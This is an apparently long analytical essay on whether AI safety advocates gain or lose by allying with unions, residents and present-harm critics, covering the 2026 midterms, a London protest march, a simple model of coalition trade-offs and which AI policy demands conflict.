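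### The midterm elections

On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and several observers credited anger about AI. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) called the winners "those united in opposition" and cited a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

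Hashim disagrees. He thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. In Buchanan's survey after the election, 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, and in an NBC poll in October, 3% called data centres the country's most important issue. In NBC's exit poll, however, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions, and a voter can care about several issues but choose a candidate because of only one.

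Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the 3% is remarkable because nobody would have given that answer in 2024. It adds that anger about data centres feeds a wider anger about prices, which came first in the October poll. But it reports that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue may have been less useful for telling them apart.

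Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favourable to the AI industry. This count alone does not show whether those records hurt them, because it does not show how many Republicans with similar records kept their seats.

In the races where AI committees supported candidates, party seems to have mattered more than anyone's position on AI. Public First backed candidates of both parties who wanted stronger safeguards, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost. The Republicans whom the industry backed also lost their competitive races. Every candidate the populist committees targeted lost, but that record is hard to interpret because, as Gage notes, most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

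### Separate campaigns without a coalition

These events fit another explanation at least as well as the pragmatic argument. Separate groups pressed their own demands and together achieved results without forming a coalition. The actors won protection for their voices and faces, residents stopped data centres, and many unrelated objectors got the ban on state laws removed. In the 2026 campaign, safety committees courted both parties while populist committees mostly attacked Republicans. A joint organisation would have had to choose between those two strategies.

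Independence may even have helped. A senator who hears the same complaint from a Republican governor, a parents' group and a union can infer that many kinds of voters share it. If the three have coordinated their message, the senator learns less, and opponents can more easily call the campaign artificial. Separate groups also avoid the delay of agreeing on a joint position.

The record does not refute the pragmatic argument, which is about passing strong laws. Most of the successes blocked something, applied to one town or protected one profession, and none is a national law that limits the most powerful AI systems. Some of the groups were also less separate than they looked, since a letter from more than 100 organisations takes coordination.

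The record is evidence against the belief that only a closely joined coalition can win. Safety advocates probably need the votes and members of other groups, but they have sometimes benefited from both without a shared platform or a joint office. Relying on this is risky, because the objectors of 2025 protected state safety laws largely by accident and could have accepted a compromise that spared only laws about children and musicians. Blackburn had negotiated something close to that.

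The new Congress may provide a better test. Before the final results, Hashim expected Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. He predicted that a bill with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models would pass early in 2027, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Progressive groups have begun to press their own demands. In October Guardrails Action threatened candidates who did not commit to safety regulations with "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). If such a bill passes, the size of the Democratic majority may explain it better than any alliance. A coalition would matter most if Republicans demanded a concession for the four votes, such as dropping either the model tests or the protections for workers.

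## How a broad coalition can lose the goal it was built for

If a coalition won those four Republican votes by dropping the model tests, it would pass a law without the provision safety advocates had joined to get. Present-harm critics would be just as badly off if the coalition dropped the protections for workers instead. Safety advocates have more reason to worry, because they usually bring fewer members and a less popular cause.

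### Four kinds of loss

Suppose 500 people who want a pause in the development of more powerful AI join a march with unions, parents and climate campaigners.

Dilution weakens a group's message or demand by making it one of many. The 500 still want a halt, but the crowd has twenty other demands, and a minister can appear to respond by granting the easiest one. The group can still march alone next time. Capture goes further and changes what the group itself wants. People who joined because of data centres elect the leaders, and two years later the group no longer campaigns for a halt and may not want to march for one on its own.

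A group can also keep its demand intact but lose its reputation through guilt by association, when outsiders judge it by what its partners say or do. It loses credibility too if its support looks manufactured, as in campaigns that critics call astroturf. Legislators who learn that a few donors paid for the organisers, coaches and placards may conclude that the crowd is weak evidence of what voters want.

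The protections against these losses conflict with each other. A group that keeps its distance from its partners is safer from guilt by association but has less say over their speakers and slogans. Publishing its accounts helps show that its support is genuine but also gives opponents a list of donors to attack.

### Why easier causes might take over

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht predicts all four. He argues against safety advocates deliberately building a mass movement. He assumes that fear of extinction cannot attract enough members, so the founders would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general.

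That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2025, but events have weakened it. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) says that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of extinction. Two people attended the group's first protest, in 2023. Signing up is easy and the news may fade, but these recruits did not need a campaign about electricity bills to interest them.

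Leicht's next premise is that the useful demands keep changing. If a movement had formed around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, or around special rules for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, he thinks its demand would already be unworkable. Experts can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but members who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal, and the movement may split. He contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single policy. Even that campaign could not transfer its supporters to another cause after it won.

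This argument is convincing for technical rules, but less so for a halt. A worldwide halt is about as large and simple a demand as leaving the European Union, and PauseAI has been making it since 2023. PauseAI UK regards its name as a safeguard, since a group called PauseAI cannot easily stop asking for a pause. Negotiators would still have to decide which systems to cover, and revise the list as the technology changed, but most members would not need to follow those details. Members could still quarrel over the details after a victory, as Leave voters did over what leaving meant.

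Campaigners also have no number that shows progress against extinction risk. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and use the number of deaths to show that they were still pursuing the same goal. Leicht adds that an apparent win can be a loss. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models, for example, campaigners might celebrate while the companies went on using those models internally.

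PauseAI has tried to solve this by creating intermediate steps that members can count. One was to get the chief executives of the three leading AI companies to say they would support a pause if everyone else paused too. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would, PauseAI told its supporters "one down, two to go". But the promise commits an executive to very little, because it takes effect only if every rival agrees. It is a less tangible win than the one residents get when they stop a data centre from being built in their town.

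Leicht concludes that the easier causes will gradually take over. If leaders cannot tell members what to demand next, or show them that the last campaign worked, members will turn to issues where the demands and the results are clear. He expects the result to be an "everything bagel of populist commitments". Legislators could then satisfy the movement with almost any AI law, including one that did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

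He says movements often go this way but does not examine any that did. The risk also depends on who sets the demands. Members can change a group's aims if they elect its leaders, but if staff run the group, members who disagree can only leave. PauseAI UK still asks for a pause after gaining tens of thousands of sign-ups, though it has had them for only a few months.

### Other people's conduct and other people's money

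Few people know much about AI safety, so the first thing they hear may settle what they think of it. Leicht believes that Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall already hurt the field, even though the press paid little attention to the connection. He expects protests to attract far more coverage. He accepts that a radical flank, the part of a movement with the most extreme demands or tactics, can help the movement's moderates, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart. He doubts the public could do so if the same donors funded both.

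An attack on the head of OpenAI gave opponents of existential-risk campaigns a way to link those campaigns to violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, under a name taken from the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

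Posting on a public server does not make someone a representative of the group that runs it, but opponents can ignore that distinction. The connection came from the existential-risk side, so it could embarrass the unions and parents' groups that might march with PauseAI. Safety advocates tend to imagine that their partners would embarrass them.

Transformer draws a different lesson from the attack. It reports that safety advocates condemned the violence while many people on social media applauded it, and argues that a broad, organised movement would give such anger a lawful outlet. It also points out that decades of climate campaigning have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. One attack cannot settle whether organising would have prevented it, but this one happened without any coalition, so staying small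 does not protect a safety movement from guilt by association.

Leicht's argument about manufactured support relies mostly on the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws. He thinks senators were moved by opposition they believed to be genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year building groups on the populist right, the ban's supporters could have traced the angry calls back to those donors. PauseAI took part in the campaign against the ban, but he thinks its role was too small beside Steve Bannon's for anyone to exploit.

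Some movement-builders answer that a vote counts the same whoever mobilised the voter, which is true on election day. But a legislator who hears from 5,000 campaigners mainly wants to know how many other people agree with them, and can tell less about that if a donor assembled the group. Leicht's account of the vote is still a guess about something that did not happen, and he offers no case in which legislators ignored a real public concern because safety donors had paid to organise the people who held it.

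### McCoy's reply, and the case for narrow groups

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of the field's "anti-politics". He warned that if safety advocates stay out of politics, Congress will write a law that leaves out their concerns. Transformer adds that a group whose issue already comes last in the polls has little prominence to lose.

McCoy's reply is effective against people who want to leave everything to private meetings with officials, but Leicht wants separate organisations that each speak for a particular group of people on the AI issues that group cares about. His model is Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047 and has made progress by campaigning against sexual-abuse images of children. Others could represent workers or artists. Such a group is hard to capture because its members already agree on its purpose. If it embarrasses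 itself, few people will blame safety advocates.

Members of a broad coalition also have their own priorities. An artists' group would probably accept a bill that protected copyright and ignored extinction risk, and safety advocates could hardly call that a betrayal. The coalition helps safety advocates only where their interests overlap with the artists'.

Funding is a harder problem. Leicht counts it as an advantage that the public would not associate these groups mainly with AI safety. But if safety donors paid for several of them and a journalist found out, the groups would look more manufactured than an open movement would. His warning that officials are tracing safety money applies here too. The plan is safest where the artists or workers organise and fund themselves, but safety advocates then have little control over what the groups ask for.

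### The London march of 28 February 2026

A march through London in February 2026 provides a small test of these fears. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against present harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier. Other partners included Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on technology companies to fund mental health programmes.

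PauseAI invited people to join what it called the "first-ever coalition march of AI activist groups" and make one demand. They would ask the head of every AI company to publicly support a "pause in principle", meaning that the company would stop if all the others did and independent auditors checked. One version of the invitation was titled "AI Safety March" and another "March Against the Machines", the name by which the event became known.

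The partners described their purpose differently from the start. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) said people had marched to demand support for a pause. It also quoted a Pull the Plug spokesperson, who complained that politicians, without asking people, were giving AI the power to change their lives and hurt children, but who did not mention a pause.

The speeches covered an even wider range of subjects. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, autonomous weapons and the need for countries to cooperate. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple over its app store, spoke about corporate power and said little about AI. Real Media's *pull the plug* reports that the philosopher Tom Stoneham spoke about electricity. He said developers of 140 planned data centres had asked for 50 gigawatts, while national demand had peaked at 45 on the coldest day of that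 February. Outside Meta's office, the host asked people in the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children.

Afterwards some of the marchers met in a church hall for a people's assembly. People at around a dozen tables discussed what worried them about AI and what to do about it, and each table chose someone to report to the room. Phil Hazelden, who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone and was attending his first protest, describes his table in *thoughts on the pause ai protest* (2026). Three of the six people there worried mostly about extinction. The table's spokesperson mentioned extinction first, then a long list of other concerns, and the final summary for the whole room did the same. In this mild form of dilution, the main concern of half the table became one item among many, though nobody had argued against it or tried to suppress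 it. Another table's spokesperson reported that everyone could agree on a right to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

#### Who thought it had worked

PauseAI UK called the march a great success in bringing together two historically opposed camps. Hazelden had mixed feelings about it. He supports most AI progress short of superintelligence, and felt he had added his presence to a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. He liked the chant "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but was lukewarm about "Pull the plug!" He did not think PauseAI had behaved badly, and might attend another of its protests, but probably not one it organised with a group he disliked.

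Another marcher, the blogger sayyesdono, had the opposite complaint. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the blogger heard too much "doomer" rhetoric from the speakers and called it "the worst possible popular front", arguing that talk of all-powerful machines repeats the industry's hype and has nothing to do with how most people encounter AI. The blogger had a low opinion of PauseAI but was encouraged by the mixed crowd and its real wish to resist.

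Both marchers believed that the other side had set the tone. Their complaints show that a joint event can put off committed supporters of either cause, which a head count would miss. But they don't establish which side dominated, because people tend to remember the speeches that annoyed them.

Hazelden said that his opinion might depend on whether journalists presented the march as being about extinction or about bad billionaires. The coverage was mixed:

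- Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, mocked the whole event for *The Spectator*. He recorded a chant about everyone dying alongside speeches on energy and attention spans, and did not mention the demand to the chief executives.
- Real Media presented it as a march for regulation by people who were "not against AI itself".
- Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), by one of its media volunteers, did report a call for a pause, but as time for the public to decide together what to build. It found the message close to Extinction Rebellion's own three demands and did not discuss human extinction.
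- Nine months later a Turkish news agency still remembered the marchers as having asked the companies to stop work on advanced AI. The recollection is in Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

Extinction Rebellion's version shows most clearly how a coalition can lose its goal, because it kept the word "pause" but changed its purpose. PauseAI wants development to stop until someone knows how to make powerful AI safe. Extinction Rebellion's pause could end as soon as the public had decided what it wanted, even if nobody yet knew how to make powerful AI safe.

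#### How many came for which cause

Nobody knows how many of the marchers supported each partner. PauseAI and Transformer put the peak crowd at about 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Evans saw 100 people at the start, and Extinction Rebellion's volunteer wrote that there were thousands.

PauseAI UK said that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers present, which would mean about 150 each. Another participant guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, or about 225 to 75. In response to a similar doubt, PauseAI UK's director said that his group had received more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and that many people had come for both.

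PauseAI's protest the previous summer drew roughly 75 people. If 150 of the February marchers were its own supporters, its turnout had doubled. If only 75 were, the partnership had produced a much larger crowd without increasing the number of people asking for a pause.

#### The partners after the march

By the end of the year the two groups were holding separate marches along the same route, from the BBC to Downing Street. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI's march on 21 November drew about 1,000 people, though Anadolu Ajansı counted only "hundreds". PauseAI had kept its focus on extinction risk. One placard at the march called AI the stupidest way to die, and in September the group had also protested outside Downing Street over the warning of a 10% chance of extinction (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026).

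Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched on 5 December and kept the name "March Against the Machines". Pull the Plug's invitation, *Let People Control AI*, listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, data centres and harm to marginalised people, and called for regulation and democratic oversight. It mentioned neither extinction nor a pause. The sign-up form offered places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. Hundreds came, including 35 people who travelled by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) quotes an organiser who called AI "extractive capitalism at its worst".

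So the event that PauseAI helped to start became a march about present harms, while PauseAI kept its own demand and drew at least as many people without a partner. Some influence also ran the other way. In September a Pull the Plug member interrupted a London technology event to say that people were frightened by a 10% chance of AI destroying everyone within ten years, and by data centres pushing the country into drought (Anadolu Ajansı, *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*). She may have taken the figure from the news rather than from PauseAI, but she saw no conflict between the two fears.

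One march of a few hundred people suggests that a coalition can dilute its goal within an afternoon, and that a group with its own name, staff and demand can recover. It cannot show what would happen in a national coalition, because the march was small, no law was at risk, and both partners could leave the next day.

### When joining is worth the loss

A group can accept some dilution if its partners make success likely enough. Let *a* be its chance of winning alone, *c* the coalition's chance of winning, and *s* the share of the group's goal that survives in what the coalition wins. Joining pays if

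*c* × *s* > *a*.

Suppose a safety group has a 5% chance of winning alone and a 20% chance in a coalition. Joining helps the group if more than a quarter of its goal survives in the coalition, because 5 is a quarter of 20. If 40% survives, the group achieves 8% of its goal on average instead of 5%. Losses worth 3% of the goal would cancel that gain, and these might include staff time, a lost donor, or supporters like Hazelden who stay at home.

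These numbers, and those in the table below, are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for any AI campaign.

| Case | Alone (*a*) | Together (*c*) | Share surviving (*s*) | Expected result (*c* × *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group, powerful partners | 5% | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Safety group, weak partners | 5% | 8% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Safety group, single-purpose alliance | 5% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
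| Large union, no guarantees | 30% | 36% | 80% | 28.8% |
| Large union, partners promise to defend its clause | 30% | 36% | 90% | 32.4% |
| Small institute studying algorithmic bias | 2% | 10% | 30% | 3% |

McCoy and Leicht disagree, but they focus on different parts of the calculation. McCoy thinks safety advocates have almost no chance alone, in which case a coalition would be worth joining even if only a small part of their goal survived. Leicht expects dilution and capture to leave very little of that goal. He also thinks guilt by association and looking like astroturf would lower the coalition's chance of winning and hurt expert groups that stayed out of it.

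Narrow alliances do well in the table because they keep almost all of the original demand. With these numbers, a group that doubles its chance of success by working with one reliable partner gets slightly more, on average, than a group that quadruples its chance by joining a broad coalition.

#### Goals that cannot be divided

The rule so far assumes that partly achieving a goal is worthwhile. This is often true for present harms. A law that protects 40% of warehouse workers from automated dismissal does roughly 40% of the good of a law that protects them all. But a halt that binds 40% of AI developers may do no good, since the others can still build the dangerous system.

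For an all-or-nothing goal, *s* becomes the chance that the demand survives intact, and the 8% becomes the chance that the safety group gets everything it wanted. The coalition wins 20% of the time, so in the other 12% of cases the group has helped to pass a law without its demand. If legislators then consider AI dealt with for several years, this could leave the group worse off than defeat would.

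It is also easy to overestimate *s*, because a coalition is more likely to win after it has dropped its most demanding clause. SB 53, for example, passed without the audits and liability in SB 1047. Suppose the demand stays in the bill 40% of the time, but the bill then has only a 10% chance of passing. The group gets its demand 4% of the time, which is worse than the 5% it had alone. If the bill passes in about 27% of the cases where the demand has been dropped, the coalition as a whole still wins 20% of the time. The right value for *s* is the share of passed bills that keep the demand, which here is one in five rather than 40%.

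#### The same rule for a present-harm group

A large union starts from a stronger position. In the table, it has a 30% chance of winning compensation for automated layoffs alone and a 36% chance if it allies with safety advocates. Joining is worthwhile only if more than 83% of the union's goal survives. If 80% survives, the union should decline, even though the coalition is more likely to win.

The union's partners could change this result by promising to oppose any bill that leaves out the compensation. If this raises the share of winning bills that keep the compensation to 90%, the union gains. But a coalition that refuses more compromises will win less often. If the coalition's chance of winning fell from 36% to 33%, the union's chance of getting compensation would be back below 30%.

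The small institute can accept much worse terms. It has a 2% chance of succeeding alone, so it gains from the coalition if just over a fifth of its goal survives. This also makes it easy to exploit, because a larger partner can trade away most of what it wants and still leave it better off than it would be alone.

The analysis so far considers only a single campaign. With dilution, a group loses part of what it wanted from one campaign, but capture reduces the share of its goal that survives in every later one. A merger risks capture, so it has to offer a group far more than a joint march does. The partners' shares also depend on each other. Both can be high if one law can include model tests and compensation for workers, but if the legislature will grant only one of them, anything that increases the union's share reduces the safety group's.

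## Which policy demands fit together and which conflict

Whether a union and a safety group can both get what they want depends largely on what each asks for. A law can require safety tests and also compensate people who lose their jobs, but it cannot both ban and protect the publication of powerful AI models. The table sorts the main demands by what each would do in practice, regardless of who supports it.

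| Group | Demand | Effect on present harms | Effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves both | Liability for damage | Victims can recover their losses | Developers have a financial reason to avoid disasters |
| | Testing before release | Can reveal discrimination or danger to children | Can reveal deception or help with weapons |
| | Whistleblower protection | Staff can report abuses | Staff can report dangerous abilities |
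| | Independent audits | Outsiders check companies' claims about fairness | Outsiders check companies' claims about control |
| Serves one at no cost to the other | Limits on chatbots for children | Protects children | Almost none |
| | Rights over digital copies of performers | Protects actors' income | None |
| | Security against theft of AI models | Little | Keeps dangerous models from criminals and hostile states |
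| | Limits on AI that improves itself | Little | Slows one route to superintelligence |
| Sets them against each other | Freedom to publish powerful models | Loosens a few companies' hold on AI | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model |
| | Federal safety rules in exchange for preemption | May cancel state protections | May bring stronger rules for the most powerful models |
| | A pause | May shield leading companies from competitors | Gives researchers time to make AI safer |

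"No cost" refers only to the measure itself, since every bill takes up some of a legislature's time. A measure can also create incentives that move it into another group. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a public fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says that the public should share in the wealth and that the companies would bear any losses. But a government that expected growing payments from AI stock would have a reason not to halt the companies' work.

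### Four measures both sides could support

Coalition partners can support liability without agreeing on which harms are likely, because courts judge harm that has already happened. This works well for present harms but not for extinction, which would leave nobody alive to sue. Even the damages for a disaster that killed thousands could exceed what the company owns. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed punitive damages for near misses, so that a company would pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the smaller accident it caused. Critics of present harms more often need access to a company's records, so that a rejected job applicant, for example, can find out how the software reached its decision.

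The wording of a liability law also determines who can sue. A bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would make developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm "to users", according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. A job applicant whom an employer rejects using AI software is not a user of that software, and neither is someone who dies in an epidemic that a criminal started with a chatbot's help. Both camps would gain if the duty covered anyone a system could foreseeably injure.

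Safety advocates and critics of present harms disagree about what AI tests should look for and when they should happen. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill (text on Congress.wiki), would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system outside a federal evaluation programme. The bill would put that programme in the Department of Energy, which maintains America's nuclear weapons and has little experience with discrimination in hiring. Safety advocates also want tests before a company uses a model internally, since it might escape from the laboratory. Present-harm critics want tests where people use the system, because a model that is harmless in one office may discriminate in another.

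Whistleblower protection places little burden on companies, and the two camps can support it without agreeing about risk, but it is easily lost in negotiations. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal AI law that included whistleblower protections, as Samp, Tobey and colleagues note in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. In July the two introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety-minded group, complained in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that the revision gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The camps also focus on different workers. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess catastrophic risks, which leaves out the contractors who label data and filter disturbing material.

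How useful an audit is to each camp depends on which harms it covers. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the June draft defined "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" for its rules on the most powerful models, but its definitions did not include discrimination. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have automated hiring tools checked for bias by race and sex, but its law does not address loss of control. Soon after enforcement began, researchers looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, partly because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Both camps therefore need auditors whom companies cannot choose for their leniency, and a regulator who checks that the audits happen. They could campaign together for these requirements and still ask for separate audits.

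### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with suitable computers run the model, study it or retrain it without permission.

People who worry about corporate power have good reasons to want developers to publish model weights. With published weights, a hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, a small company can build a product without paying a rival, and a researcher can look for bias without the developer's cooperation. But publication spreads power less evenly than it seems to. Training a leading model still costs far more than most organisations can afford, and running the largest ones takes expensive hardware. Developers can also publish weights while keeping the training data secret, which the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers had asked for in 2023.

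Safety advocates object that once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas it can switch off a dangerous model on its own servers. A law that lets a court block a dangerous model would have little effect on those copies either. People who download a model can also remove its safety training, as researchers did with Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200.

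People within each camp also disagree about this. People have used downloadable image generators to produce sexual images of children, so child-safety groups may want limits that other present-harm critics reject. Some safety researchers depend on published weights to study how models work, and some fear a company with sole control of a superintelligence as much as an AI that nobody controls.

A coalition could ask for strict testing before publication but exempt older or weaker models. That would preserve most of the benefits to hospitals and researchers but still reserve the most powerful models for the companies that built them. Critics of present harms might accept this if outside researchers had a legal right to examine those models, but people who want to end the companies' exclusive control would not.

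### State laws traded for federal safety rules

Several federal proposals in 2026 offered new safety rules in exchange for preemption of state laws. Supporters want one national standard. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork". According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption before Trahan agreed, and the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

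Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu described "intense" opposition from civil rights, labour and safety groups, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, told Gizmodo that the draft gave up child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return".

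In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes what it would do:

- The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model, but no other agency or official could suspend one.
- The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
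- It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
- The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but leave child-safety and civil rights laws alone.

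The last provision mostly put safety advocates' own state laws at risk, whereas the usual fear about a coalition is that they will give up other people's protections to get a federal law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would also override these laws, but Hashim considers Anthropic's bill to offer much weaker safeguards in return. Its evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm from leaving it available. He found better provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

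Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the trade in principle, writing that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes "a very strong federal standard" (reply quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to revise the wording so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He also argued that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was not a very strong standard, and that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes cannot be undone.

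These terms gave the two camps no reason to disagree, since the bill offered neither of them much. They had already taken a joint position that spring in a letter, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), which asked Congress to make federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. Its signatories include the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and three groups that work on AI safety (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Future of Life Institute).

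An offer of stronger federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws could divide the two campaigns. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to make such a trade, with a duty of care for AI companies and government power to block unsafe models. A safety advocate who expects superintelligence within three years might accept, because a state cannot stop what happens in another state and there may be little time to wait for a better bill. Someone who relies on a state law against biased hiring software could lose a working protection in return for rules about models that employers may never use. The campaigns could prevent this conflict by agreeing in advance to support overriding only state laws on catastrophic risk, and only where the federal rule is stronger.

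### The data-centre moratorium

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a different kind of bargain, which would stop all construction until Congress had dealt with both sets of concerns. The Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt work on new AI data centres and upgrades to existing ones. It would cover any site that develops or runs AI at scale, as well as other sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling. Those other sites could include some scientific supercomputers.

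Congress could end the halt only by passing laws that meet three sets of conditions:

- The government reviews AI products before release, to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the approval of affected communities.

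The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and related hardware to countries without comparable laws, which at present would mean nearly every country.

The conditions would keep Congress from lifting the moratorium after meeting only one partner's demand. If it passed a law on electricity bills, construction would stay frozen until it had also dealt with jobs and safety. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium and end that protection. The halt could also last indefinitely if Congress took the condition about displaced workers literally, because nobody knows how to prevent every job loss from AI.

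Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes Sanders's proposal as a possible rallying point for residents, unions, child-safety campaigners and safety advocates, but suggests they are unlikely to unite. Residents may lose interest once a developer has left their town. The technology writer Brian Merchant told the newsletter that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". One forecaster put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero".

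For safety advocates, the moratorium is an indirect tool. Companies could keep training more powerful models in their existing data centres, and could divert computing power from customers to training. But the moratorium draws on public opposition to local data centres. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* cites surveys in which this opposition rose from 49% in March to 61% in July, and another pollster's finding of 75% in August. In July, New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium.

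#### How much water data centres use

Water use is the reason news reports most often give for local opposition to data centres, according to an analysis cited in Understanding AI. The newsletter itself says this concern is greatly exaggerated, since data centres use little water compared with factories, farming or leisure. Some safety advocates agree, which makes them awkward partners for residents who have organised around water use.

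National figures support the newsletter. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. Golf courses used roughly 550 billion gallons in 2020, about thirty times as much. Including the power stations that supply data centres adds about 211 billion gallons and narrows the gap. The laboratory expected the largest data centres alone to directly consume between 16 and 33 billion gallons in 2028, and companies have announced a lot of construction since that forecast.

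Residents of a dry area can still be right to worry about how much water data centres use, even though the country as a whole has little cause to. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of all the water consumed in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon.

If a safety group endorsed the claim that AI is draining the nation's water, it would risk losing the technical credibility its partners value. It could instead support residents who want to know how much water a proposed site would take, and from where. The moratorium bill would require a public report every three months on each data centre's water use, and Congress could adopt that requirement without halting construction.

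#### Unions on opposite sides

Labour unions are among the largest groups campaigning against present AI harms, and they disagree about data centres. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) describes how building-trades unions have defended projects at council meetings, sometimes when nobody else would. These unions opposed a statewide moratorium in Maine, new standards in Illinois and an end to Virginia's tax exemption for data centres.

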